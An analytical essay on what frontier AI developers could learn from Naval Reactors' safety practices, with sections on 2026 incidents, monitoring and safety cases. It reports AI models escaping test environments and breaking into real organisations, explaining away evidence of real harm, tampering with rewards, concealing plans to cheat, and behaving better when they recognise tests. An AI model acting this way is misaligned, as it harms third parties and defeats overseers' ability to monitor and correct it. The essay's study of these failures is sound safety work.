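NASA began its exchange with the Navy in August 2002, after the space shuttle programme had gone 16 years without losing a crew. Its team studied SUBSAFE first and met NR's staff in October. In January 2003 Navy officials visited the Kennedy Space Center, where they watched a launch review and saw the shuttle *Columbia* up close. The team held a longer meeting with NR on 30 January. *Columbia* broke up two days later, killing all seven astronauts.

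NASA suspended the exchange until mid-April and published its report on NR in July 2003. In the report's summary, the team concluded that NR had built safety so thoroughly into its ordinary work that it hardly needed a separate safety office. The team also advised NASA to strengthen its independent safety organisations and give them a larger role in important decisions. The two conclusions can be consistent. NR could trust its project engineers with safety because it had spent decades choosing and training them. NASA could not quickly do the same, so independent checks were a reasonable substitute.

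The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff lacked resources and independence. The agency's first briefings had led the board to expect a vigorous safety organisation in which anyone could stop an operation. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* describes how NASA built a strong safety programme after the Apollo fire of 1967 and then let it decay. The programme kept its name, but contractors took over many of its functions and others disappeared.

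The board drew on Perrow and the high-reliability researchers, and compared NASA with NR and SUBSAFE. It praised NR for encouraging dissent and for teaching its staff about the loss of *Challenger*. In its executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published, the board called for an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications and any exceptions to them. Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

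But NR's director decides his own programme's margins. The board's proposal looked more like SUBSAFE, which has separate authorities. NASA's experience therefore provides little evidence about whether NR's structure would work elsewhere.

NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who appointed senior engineers to control standards in their own subjects. The Navy had a similar scheme for its technical experts. NASA soon changed the arrangement, and by 2007 its rules gave technical authority to engineering, safety and medical officials at its research and flight centres. These officials were outside the project managers' chain of command and could take a disagreement up to the head of the agency. This kept the independence the board had proposed, but in a less centralised form.

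The effect on safety is hard to measure. An independent task group found that NASA had met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again, according to BTW Media. But the next shuttle, in July 2005, also shed a large piece of insulating foam, which was what had destroyed *Columbia*, and NASA stopped flights again for a year. Seven members of the group, including William Wegner, who had been Rickover's deputy for many years, had doubts about the wider effort. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) warned that judging the conditions one at a time might leave a misleading "impression of accomplishment".

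The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew and retired in 2011. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of completing 22 flights safely would have been

(111/113)^22 ≈ 0.68,

or about 68 percent, so the later record is very weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting each shuttle's heat shield in orbit, and these changes probably deserve much of the credit for any improvement.

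NASA also had pressures that NR mostly avoids. Before the accident, it gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. Leveson and colleagues later modelled NASA's programme for returning to the Moon. In their simulation, pushing people to work faster made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because they had to redo so much work.

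### Which practices moved

| Copy | Practices that moved | Practices left behind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw at the Atomic Energy Commission | Central technical control, detailed standards | Responsibility for the reactors in service, openness to bad news | A good test reactor, but high costs and a revolt by scientists |
| INPO | Expert inspections, training standards, shared reports of faults | Control of design, choice of staff | Large improvements, with several other likely causes |
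| NASA | Technical authority outside the project, more attention to dissent | One office responsible for both the project and its safety | Too few flights to tell |

The practices that spread best left each organisation in charge of its own work. A power company could accept visiting inspectors and better training without giving up control of its reactors. Shaw took more control from the laboratories and met much more resistance. Power companies were also willing to accept criticism because they feared that another Three Mile Island would ruin them all, and Shaw had no comparable fear to draw on.

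INPO's experience also suggests that a good internal system does not replace an outside regulator. Its inspections ran alongside those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and at Peach Bottom it needed the regulator's help. NR has operated without such a regulator, but none of the three attempts to copy it shows that another organisation could.

None of the copies reproduced NR's way of selecting people, which Krahn rated above its training. INPO hired former Navy people for its own staff, but it could not interview every reactor operator in the country. No copy put one long-serving director in charge of a machine from design to disposal, either. These two practices are the hardest to copy because they require control over careers, budgets and equipment for decades. The copies also provide the least evidence about them.

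## Practices that frontier AI developers could adopt

NR's interviews and its long-serving director are hard to copy, but an AI developer could adopt some of NR's smaller practices within months. Researchers have proposed similar practices since 2018, mostly for other organisations.

### Who has proposed it

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, argued in 2018 that when people use AI for high-risk work, the people and the AI system together must function as a high-reliability organisation. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues named organisational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophic AI risk. They recommended internal auditors, a chief risk officer and several layers of defence.

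Later proposals go into more detail. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designed safeguards for an imagined government project to build AI as capable as people. One safeguard borrows from a Cold War system for rushing urgent intelligence to the president, which cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) appeals to aviation, medicine, nuclear power and computer security, and argues that the worse and less reversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence for safety should be. In a pilot sample of ten AI safety papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim, though with so few papers in the sample, the true share of papers that do so could be as high as 28 percent.

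These arguments are about hazardous work in general and do not depend on NR's example. An argument based on NR has to name one of its practices and explain what that practice would prevent at an AI company.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn against picking out practices in this way. They think that the AI industry already puts too much faith in isolated fixes and rituals, and that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives. Rickover had much the same complaint about the admiral who wanted a single NR procedure. But Kroll and colleagues also recommend particular practices, including senior safety posts, traceable decisions and room for "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault. A company can reasonably start with one practice if it checks whether the practice catches problems. The accidents of 2026 allow a rough check on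 paper.

### The tests that reached real targets

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. It found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations, in 6 of 141,006 test runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

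The tests measured hacking skill. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional computer network. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed the fault.

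Before NR starts a new reactor, a team from headquarters examines the crew, and the director must authorise the start. If Anthropic had required something similar for these tests, a reviewer from outside the team running them would have had a list of prerequisites and asked for evidence that each was in place.

| What went wrong | Could a review before the test have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The environment had an open internet connection | Yes, by trying to reach an outside address from inside it |
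| Each company misunderstood what the other had set up | Yes, if one person had to sign for the network check |
| The instructions set no limits on where the model could search | Yes, by reading them |
| Nobody was monitoring the runs live | Yes |
| In two incidents, the model could not reach its intended target | Often, by attempting the exercise first |
| A fictional target had the same name as a real organisation | Only if someone thought to search for the name |
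| Models explained away signs that the systems were real | No |
| Models carried on when their actions could do real harm | No |

The network check is the most valuable item on the list, and a rehearsal would have been a poor substitute for it. At a rate of 6 in 141,006, the chance that 100 rehearsal runs would include an incident is

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^100 ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4 percent. The rate was presumably higher in the environments that had the fault, but one attempt to reach the internet would have exposed the open connection straight away.

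NR's habit of assuming that a safety component has failed would also have helped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A reviewer who assumed the configuration was wrong would have found almost nothing else to stop the model.

The same review could have approved two other tests that went wrong. In one, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. In the other, OpenAI's models got out of a supposedly sealed environment through a flaw that nobody knew about. Live monitoring would have been a better protection in both cases. It would also have had time to work in Anthropic's incidents, since each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of activity.

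A review of the environment also could not have revealed what was wrong with the models. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later revised that judgement after finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless about real harm. When researchers reran parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated a problem this serious.

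The table also benefits from hindsight. An engineer could have been expected to check the network, because the test depended on isolation, but few would have thought to look up the fictional company's name.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models. It then asked every outside organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. Before a test, the organisation should confirm that the network is closed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that the exercise has a solution. It should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and monitor every run. These checks are close to an NR prerequisite review, but the rules do not require a particular person to sign for them.

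### A name for each decision

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish is the company's "responsible scaling officer", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework required this officer to approve important training and deployment decisions. OpenAI's 2025 framework left final decisions to the chief executive or someone he designated.

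NR also has a director at the top, but it makes an engineer responsible for each valve too. Neither company's framework assigns responsibility at that level, where the July failures began. Rickover would have asked who had confirmed that the network was closed, and perhaps no one had.

Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless" culture of reviewing accidents. Many safety researchers would approve, because an accident usually has several causes, and an engineer who expects to be blamed for all of them has a reason to hide mistakes. A named person can also easily become a scapegoat.

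Even when a company has good reason not to look for a culprit after a failure, it can still make a named person responsible beforehand. The engineer who signs for a network check knows that nobody else will do it, and can refuse to let the test begin. If something still goes wrong, reviewers can ask what misled her without punishing her. Naming someone is most useful where two organisations share a job, because each can easily assume that the other has done the checking.

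### Agreement and dissent in writing

At Naval Reactors, every affected group must agree to a decision in writing, and a refusal sends the dispute up to the director. AI companies have mostly promised something narrower. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, for example, let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the responsible scaling officer. An engineer who thinks a training run is unsafe even though the policy allows it needs another way to object.

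Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel through which dissenters' objections must be resolved as well as recorded. A dissenter could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case. NR's engineers sign their dissents, so they don't have the protection of anonymity.

Fear of punishment became a public issue at OpenAI in October 2026, when the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but even a justified dismissal can discourage dissent if the remaining staff do not believe the explanation.

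Concurrence might also help in a more ordinary case, the checking of Anthropic's training environments. These are the tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding success. Some have flaws that let the model earn the reward by cheating, and Anthropic has found that these contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month, found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, and required each repaired one to pass a new review.

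Some flawed environments still got through because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms. Under NR's rules, a reviewer would have needed the agreement of someone responsible for the checks to dismiss a warning, and a disagreement would have gone to a more senior person. Anthropic has said it is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

A developer could require concurrence letters like NR's for only a few kinds of decision, such as removing a model's safeguards, opening a network connection or overriding a safety warning. Requiring them for everything would paralyse a company that changes its software many times a day. Skipping the checks also caused delay, since Anthropic eventually had to stop for a month to catch up.

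### Examined operators

The new rules for Anthropic's testing partners cover the environment, the instructions and the monitoring, but not the people who run the tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) does require outside evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. Naval Reactors would also have examined evaluators on this expertise.

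Deciding what to examine is difficult. Reactor physics changes little over a career, but much of what an AI engineer learns is out of date within a year or two. AI engineering also has no agreed body of knowledge, so a written exam could end up testing vocabulary. The cheating at Charleston showed that people can also pass written exams without knowing the answers.

A practical examination would avoid much of this. The company could give a candidate 20 practice environments and hide a fault in 5 of them, such as an open connection or an exercise with no solution. A candidate who found only 3 of the 5 would need more training before approving a real test. The company could also check whether people with high scores later missed fewer real faults.

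Automated reviewers should take the same examination, because people increasingly rely on them. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to give much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

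Anthropic tested its monitors on its three main incidents, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the worst incident because that reasoning led the monitors to treat the incident as not real.

A model's own restraint and a monitor that reads its reasoning can fail from a shared cause, like two pumps of the same make. If the model wrongly concludes that its actions are harmless, its reasoning may mislead the monitor too. A monitor that watches only network traffic is more like a pump of a different make, because nothing the model writes about its intentions changes where the traffic goes.

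### Reports of small deviations

The July disclosures are good evidence that companies should share reports with each other. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that it could reach had not noticed anything. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have found it.

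The true delay was longer. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic has also reported a lapse in its protections against biological weapons. The filters meant to block dangerous help did not run on some of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. NR would want to hear about a lapse like this even if nobody had misused the models, because it shows that a barrier can be missing for eleven months without anyone noticing.

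Anthropic now says it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. This is useful, but NR's crews report much smaller events. In its August search, Anthropic found several faults in its internal test environments that models had used without harming any outside system. Other developers may well have the same faults, and they would learn more from a technical report on each than from a one-sentence mention.

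Companies have a strong reason not to write such reports. A developer that searches carefully and publishes the results may face lawsuits and letters from Congress, while one that never looks has nothing to disclose. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that claim, although the court has yet to test it.

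NR and the nuclear power industry dealt with this by circulating most of their reports privately. AI developers could send detailed reports to a shared body that passes the lessons on, as INPO does for power stations. Outside evaluators could check that each company was actually looking for problems. The public would still need some figures, which should show how much a company searched as well as what it found, because four incidents in 481 million records is a far lower rate than four in a few thousand.

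### Inspectors inside the company

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI and promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day. At the end of the month, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will also investigate the four hacking incidents for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR.

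On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with its own task. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce will have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

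Critics thought OpenAI's terms were much too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, although assessors can ask for others. The company replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's promise.

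Anthropic's evaluators have more access, but the public sees only part of what they find. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

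METR could at least tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic had more power under an earlier agreement, which allowed it to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did not use the veto or remove anything from the review.

Evaluators' independence also depends on their financial ties to developers. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm it also chose as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess,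 and Rickover would have agreed.

These embedded evaluators are outsiders who assess a developer and report on it, so they are closer to the civilian bodies that review NR's new designs than to NR's resident inspectors, who worked for NR and could stop a contractor's unsafe work. They could become stronger than the civilian bodies because they can follow a model through training and use. But the July failures happened in a contractor's environment. Under NR's approach, Anthropic would have placed an engineer at Irregular with the power to stop a run.

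Anthropic has automated part of an inspector's role. In its internal tests, a live monitor now blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. An inspector would still be useful for problems that no monitor detects, such as a team that has started to ignore the alerts.

Giving that power to an outsider is more controversial. A mistaken order could waste an expensive training run, and the evaluator would not bear the cost. But stopping an AI test is usually safe, unlike shutting down a submarine's reactor deep underwater. NR's inspectors also rarely had to give such orders. A developer could begin by letting evaluators halt only tests that run without safeguards, and have a senior manager decide when to restart them.

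Without such power, the outcome depends on whether managers listen. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that safety cases should precede further frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NR's safety reports on new reactors serve a similar purpose.

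Outside testing of AI models has usually come only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. A developer that wrote a safety case before training would at least have to consider what a half-trained model might do.

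An experiment by Anthropic suggests that developers should assume a model may try to get around their safeguards. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

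A developer could therefore assume that the model will try to escape, much as NR's designers assume that a control rod will stick. Suppose that the computers used for training block all outgoing traffic, and that a separate monitor ends the run if any traffic gets through. The developer would have to show that either safeguard is enough if the other fails, and that one mistake, such as an error in a shared settings file, could not disable both.

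Nobody knows before training what the model will be able to do. Navaie adds that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might encounter, and that a capable model may behave well only because it recognises a test. But a developer can make an argument about containment without predicting the model's character in detail, and can revise that argument as training goes on. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests new reports at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used grows by a set amount, and whenever a listed capability appears. The developer would then have to produce a new safety case before each main stage.

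This works less well once employees start using the model for their own work. A model that writes software and runs experiments needs access to the company's systems, so the developer has to argue mainly that the model will behave well rather than that it is contained. The July incidents showed how little warning the existing tests can give.

Someone also has to decide whether the case is good enough. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A developer that both writes and approves the case can settle such a doubt in its own favour.

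## What naval reactors had that frontier AI lacks

NR also writes and approves its own safety reports, so it could settle doubts in its own favour. But its engineers can check much of what a report claims against physics. For example, they can calculate how hot the water should get, then run the plant and measure the temperature. AI developers have no theory of their models that would let them do the same, and I think this matters more than any difference in discipline.

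### Requirements, predictions and tests

NR sets requirements that its designers can meet and allows very few exceptions. NASA contrasted this with its space shuttle programme, where many requirements were really goals. Engineers expected parts of the shuttle to miss them, and the programme manager signed a waiver each time one did.

A test tells engineers more if they have predicted the result. Suppose a plant's emergency cooling has to remove 7 megawatts of decay heat, and the water must not warm by more than 40 °C on its way through the core. The designers choose pumps that move 70 kilograms of water a second. Hot water under pressure takes about 5 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by one degree, so they expect a rise of

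7,000 ÷ (70 × 5) = 20 °C.

In the test, the water warms by 25 °C. The plant passes, but the engineers now know that only about 56 kilograms of water a second is getting through, so they look for the cause. It may be a valve that does not open fully today and will stick next year, which an inspector who recorded only "pass" would have missed.

An AI developer usually has no predicted value to compare with a test result. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's skill at predicting text will improve with more training, but the abilities that come with that skill can still surprise them, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. If a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests in a test, nobody can say whether the expected figure was 96 percent or 99.9, so the result cannot reveal a hidden fault.

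Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related complaint about AI safety cases. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the argument for its safety. AI safety cases rely much more on the developer's failure to find problems in a finished model.

Engineers of critical systems first work out what could go wrong and what the system must do to prevent it, then show that the system does it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2025), who have worked on safety-critical software for decades, trace modern aircraft accidents to failures in the first step and know of none caused by a failure in the second. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

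Both tasks are harder for a general-purpose AI model. Its developer cannot know everything customers will use it for, or show how a learned model will behave in every circumstance.

Even a narrow system can have the wrong specification. Kroll and colleagues describe an algorithm that chose which American patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of patients' past treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had received less treatment for the same illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their needs, even though it predicted cost as intended.

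### Achiam's specification and Byrnes's reply

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI developers should write specifications anyway. In 2021 he wrote that people who fear a catastrophe from AI had rejected other fields' safety practices wholesale, and called this one of the dumbest mistakes ever made by otherwise very smart people. The next year he wrote that the specifications he had in mind would run to hundreds of pages and set out, for each use of a model, how it should behave and how much error is acceptable.

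This is how most engineering makes a vague goal testable. Developers have since moved in Achiam's direction, writing long documents on how a model should respond to requests such as those for medical advice or for help with a biological weapon.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Byrnes previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where he saw how colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and an instrument for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere, though he did not work on these projects himself.

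The programme's engineers knew what an instrument had to measure, how often, and with how much error. They knew the temperatures and vibrations it would meet. They could calculate its performance from the properties of its parts, and they tested it to check the calculation.

Byrnes then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have given Bezos a specification that covered cloud computing, because he and his employees had not yet invented that business. Such an AGI would be valuable because it did things nobody had thought of, so a document listing the right action in each situation would defeat the purpose.

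Byrnes still thinks AI needs engineering discipline, and he regards the practices he describes as the minimum needed for any chance of success. The spacecraft's instrument had to work the first time it reached the sun, and he thinks AGI systems will have to behave well the first time they get a real chance to take power from people. A specification for such a system would presumably have to describe its motives instead of its actions, but Byrnes says he does not know how to write or test one. He also doubts that any existing AI company has the skill, culture or time required.

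Achiam and Byrnes agree that the discipline is necessary but disagree about whether anyone knows enough to apply it. Byrnes has the better argument about a system that runs a company alone for years, while Achiam has the better one about a model that answers customers' questions, because testers can check that model against a written standard. Much of their disagreement arises because they have different systems in mind, and developers are trying to get from the model that answers questions to the system that runs a company.

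### Narrower targets and forbidden outcomes

Several commenters on Byrnes's essay thought he had asked too much of engineering. One compared AI to cars. Vehicle engineers can make brakes reliable without solving every problem that cars cause, and AI engineers might similarly make a model resist a particular kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time.

Byrnes answered that this is like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. A model that performs a task reliably in familiar conditions can still fail badly in unfamiliar ones. The target also offers less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

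Other commenters proposed specifying only what a system must not do. One suggested using the law as a ready-made list. Another recommended Nancy Leveson's methods, which start with the outcomes designers want to prevent and work back to the conditions that allow them. Byrnes had anticipated this approach, and expects a capable system that follows the letter of a list to find loopholes, however long the list is. If the system followed the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will follow either the letter or the spirit.

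I think the commenters are partly right, because NR's main requirement, that the core must not melt, is also negative. This requirement works because engineers can translate it into limits on things they can measure. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that operators can judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without following what happens inside each fuel element. If a measurement leaves the safe region, a separate and much simpler device can shut the reactor down.

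An AI developer can also build simple guards around a model it does not understand. One commenter suggested limiting computing power and electricity, with a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Another proposed restricting the most capable systems to bounded tasks, such as proving theorems that a computer can check. These guards would block some actions, but much of the possible harm could come through channels the developer intends to leave open, such as written answers. A dangerous recipe and a harmless one are both text, and developers have no instrument that reliably tells them apart.

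Another suggestion was to have many copies of a model check each other. Like the two pumps, the copies can fail from a shared cause. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of behaving badly, three independent copies will all fail together once in a billion times. If a tenth of the failures affect all three, that rises to about once in 10,000. Copies of one model share all their training, so the true share is probably higher than a tenth.

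### Models that recognise a test

A reactor behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but language models often detect that they are being tested, and this can change their behaviour.

In 2025 a group led by Joe Needham asked several models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also behaved better when it believed someone was testing it, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones, which probably find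 tests easier to spot.

Models also make the opposite mistake. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real.

If a model can tell when it is being tested, even a large set of clean tests can be nearly worthless. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without bad behaviour put the upper limit on its rate at 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90 percent of the tests and would misbehave only when it thought the situation was real, only the other 300 count, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If nobody knows how many tests the model recognised, the results set no useful limit.

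Engineers have met this problem before. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and clean up the exhaust only while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. AI developers can likewise monitor real use, but only once the model is in service.

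NR has a version of this problem, because a crew knows when examiners have come aboard. Its shipyard inspectors usually arrived unannounced. In some ways models are easier to examine than sailors. A developer can run the same model through a situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, and can also look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test. When Anthropic suppressed such signals in one of its models in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This gives researchers a way to correct for a model recognising tests, but nobody has shown that it detects every case.

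### Slow faults and slow changes

NR designs its reactors so that faults develop slowly enough for the crew to respond. An AI model can issue commands faster than a person can read them. However, Anthropic's incidents lasted for hours while nobody watched, so speed was not the main problem.

AI is easier to make safe in one respect, because a model has no decay heat. If it runs on the developer's own computers, it stops when someone cuts the power. But the developer cannot switch off a stolen copy. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, a company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model.

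NR's designs also changed slowly. By 2003, NR had produced 27 designs in about 55 years, or one every two years, and had gained an average of 200 reactor-years of experience with each. Anthropic alone released seven Claude models in 2025.

A popular model gathers experience quickly. Suppose it has 100 million conversations a day. After 100 days without a disaster, the upper limit on the disaster rate is 3 in 10 billion conversations, far lower per use than any reactor programme could demonstrate. But at that volume, the limit still allows a disaster about every 33 days. The company may have replaced the model before the figure becomes reassuring.

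A new AI model may also be able to do something its predecessor could not do at all, whereas every NR reactor makes heat. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, doubled. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one.

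Admiral Bowman gave Congress a list of questions that NR asks about even minor problems, including "Is this within our design, test, and operational experience?" (Bowman, in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*). For a frontier model the answer will often be no, because the developer has trained it to do things that earlier models could not.

Companies also revise their rules much faster than NR does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Some of the changes were harmless, including two in April that Anthropic describes as clarifications readers had asked for. A young field should revise its rules often, but frequent changes give engineers who have to follow the rules, and outsiders who want to hold the company to them, less time to learn what they require.

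### Starting without experience

It is unfair to compare a mature NR with an industry only a few years old. In 1953 Rickover's engineers had no operating record either. Most of the procedures and technical manuals that NASA admired in 2003 came from the 50 years in between.

The engineers of 1953 had well-tested physics and established codes for pressure vessels, and they usually knew which choice was safer. If they were unsure how much shielding a reactor needed, they could add more. AI developers often do not know which choice is safer. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat. It went on cheating but stopped writing about it, so the correction made the problem harder to detect.

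Kroll and colleagues would object that this exaggerates how unusual AI is, and that other industries' methods for studying accidents also apply to it. They also reject arguments about catastrophes from hypothetical future systems. Their argument is convincing for a model that a hospital uses to schedule patients, because the hospital can limit what the model controls and watch the results. It is less convincing for a model that developers want to act alone in situations they have not foreseen.

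Limits on deployment could also serve as margins. A developer that does not know how a model will behave can give it fewer users, less money to spend, or no access to the internet. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends requiring staff to report dangerous abilities well before those abilities reach the level that would force a halt.

Suppose experts decide that a score of 60 on a test of weapons knowledge would be too dangerous. Better prompting has sometimes added 15 points to a model's score, and a model can gain up to 20 points between one test and the next. The developer should then stop and review at

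60 − 15 − 20 = 25.

This is a real margin, and developers could adopt it now. Its weak point is the figure of 60. Engineers can burst pipes to find the pressure at which they fail, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment to find the score at which a model helps someone cause a massacre.

Such a margin also costs money, because a model with no internet access is less useful and a company that stops at 25 may lose customers to one that stops at 50.

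### Competition and the pledge to pause

NR had less trouble getting the money and time its margins required. If it delayed a submarine, no competitor could sell the Navy one instead. According to Bowman, NR's engineers first worked out which solutions to a problem were technically acceptable, then chose among those by cost and schedule. If they needed more time or money, they asked for it.

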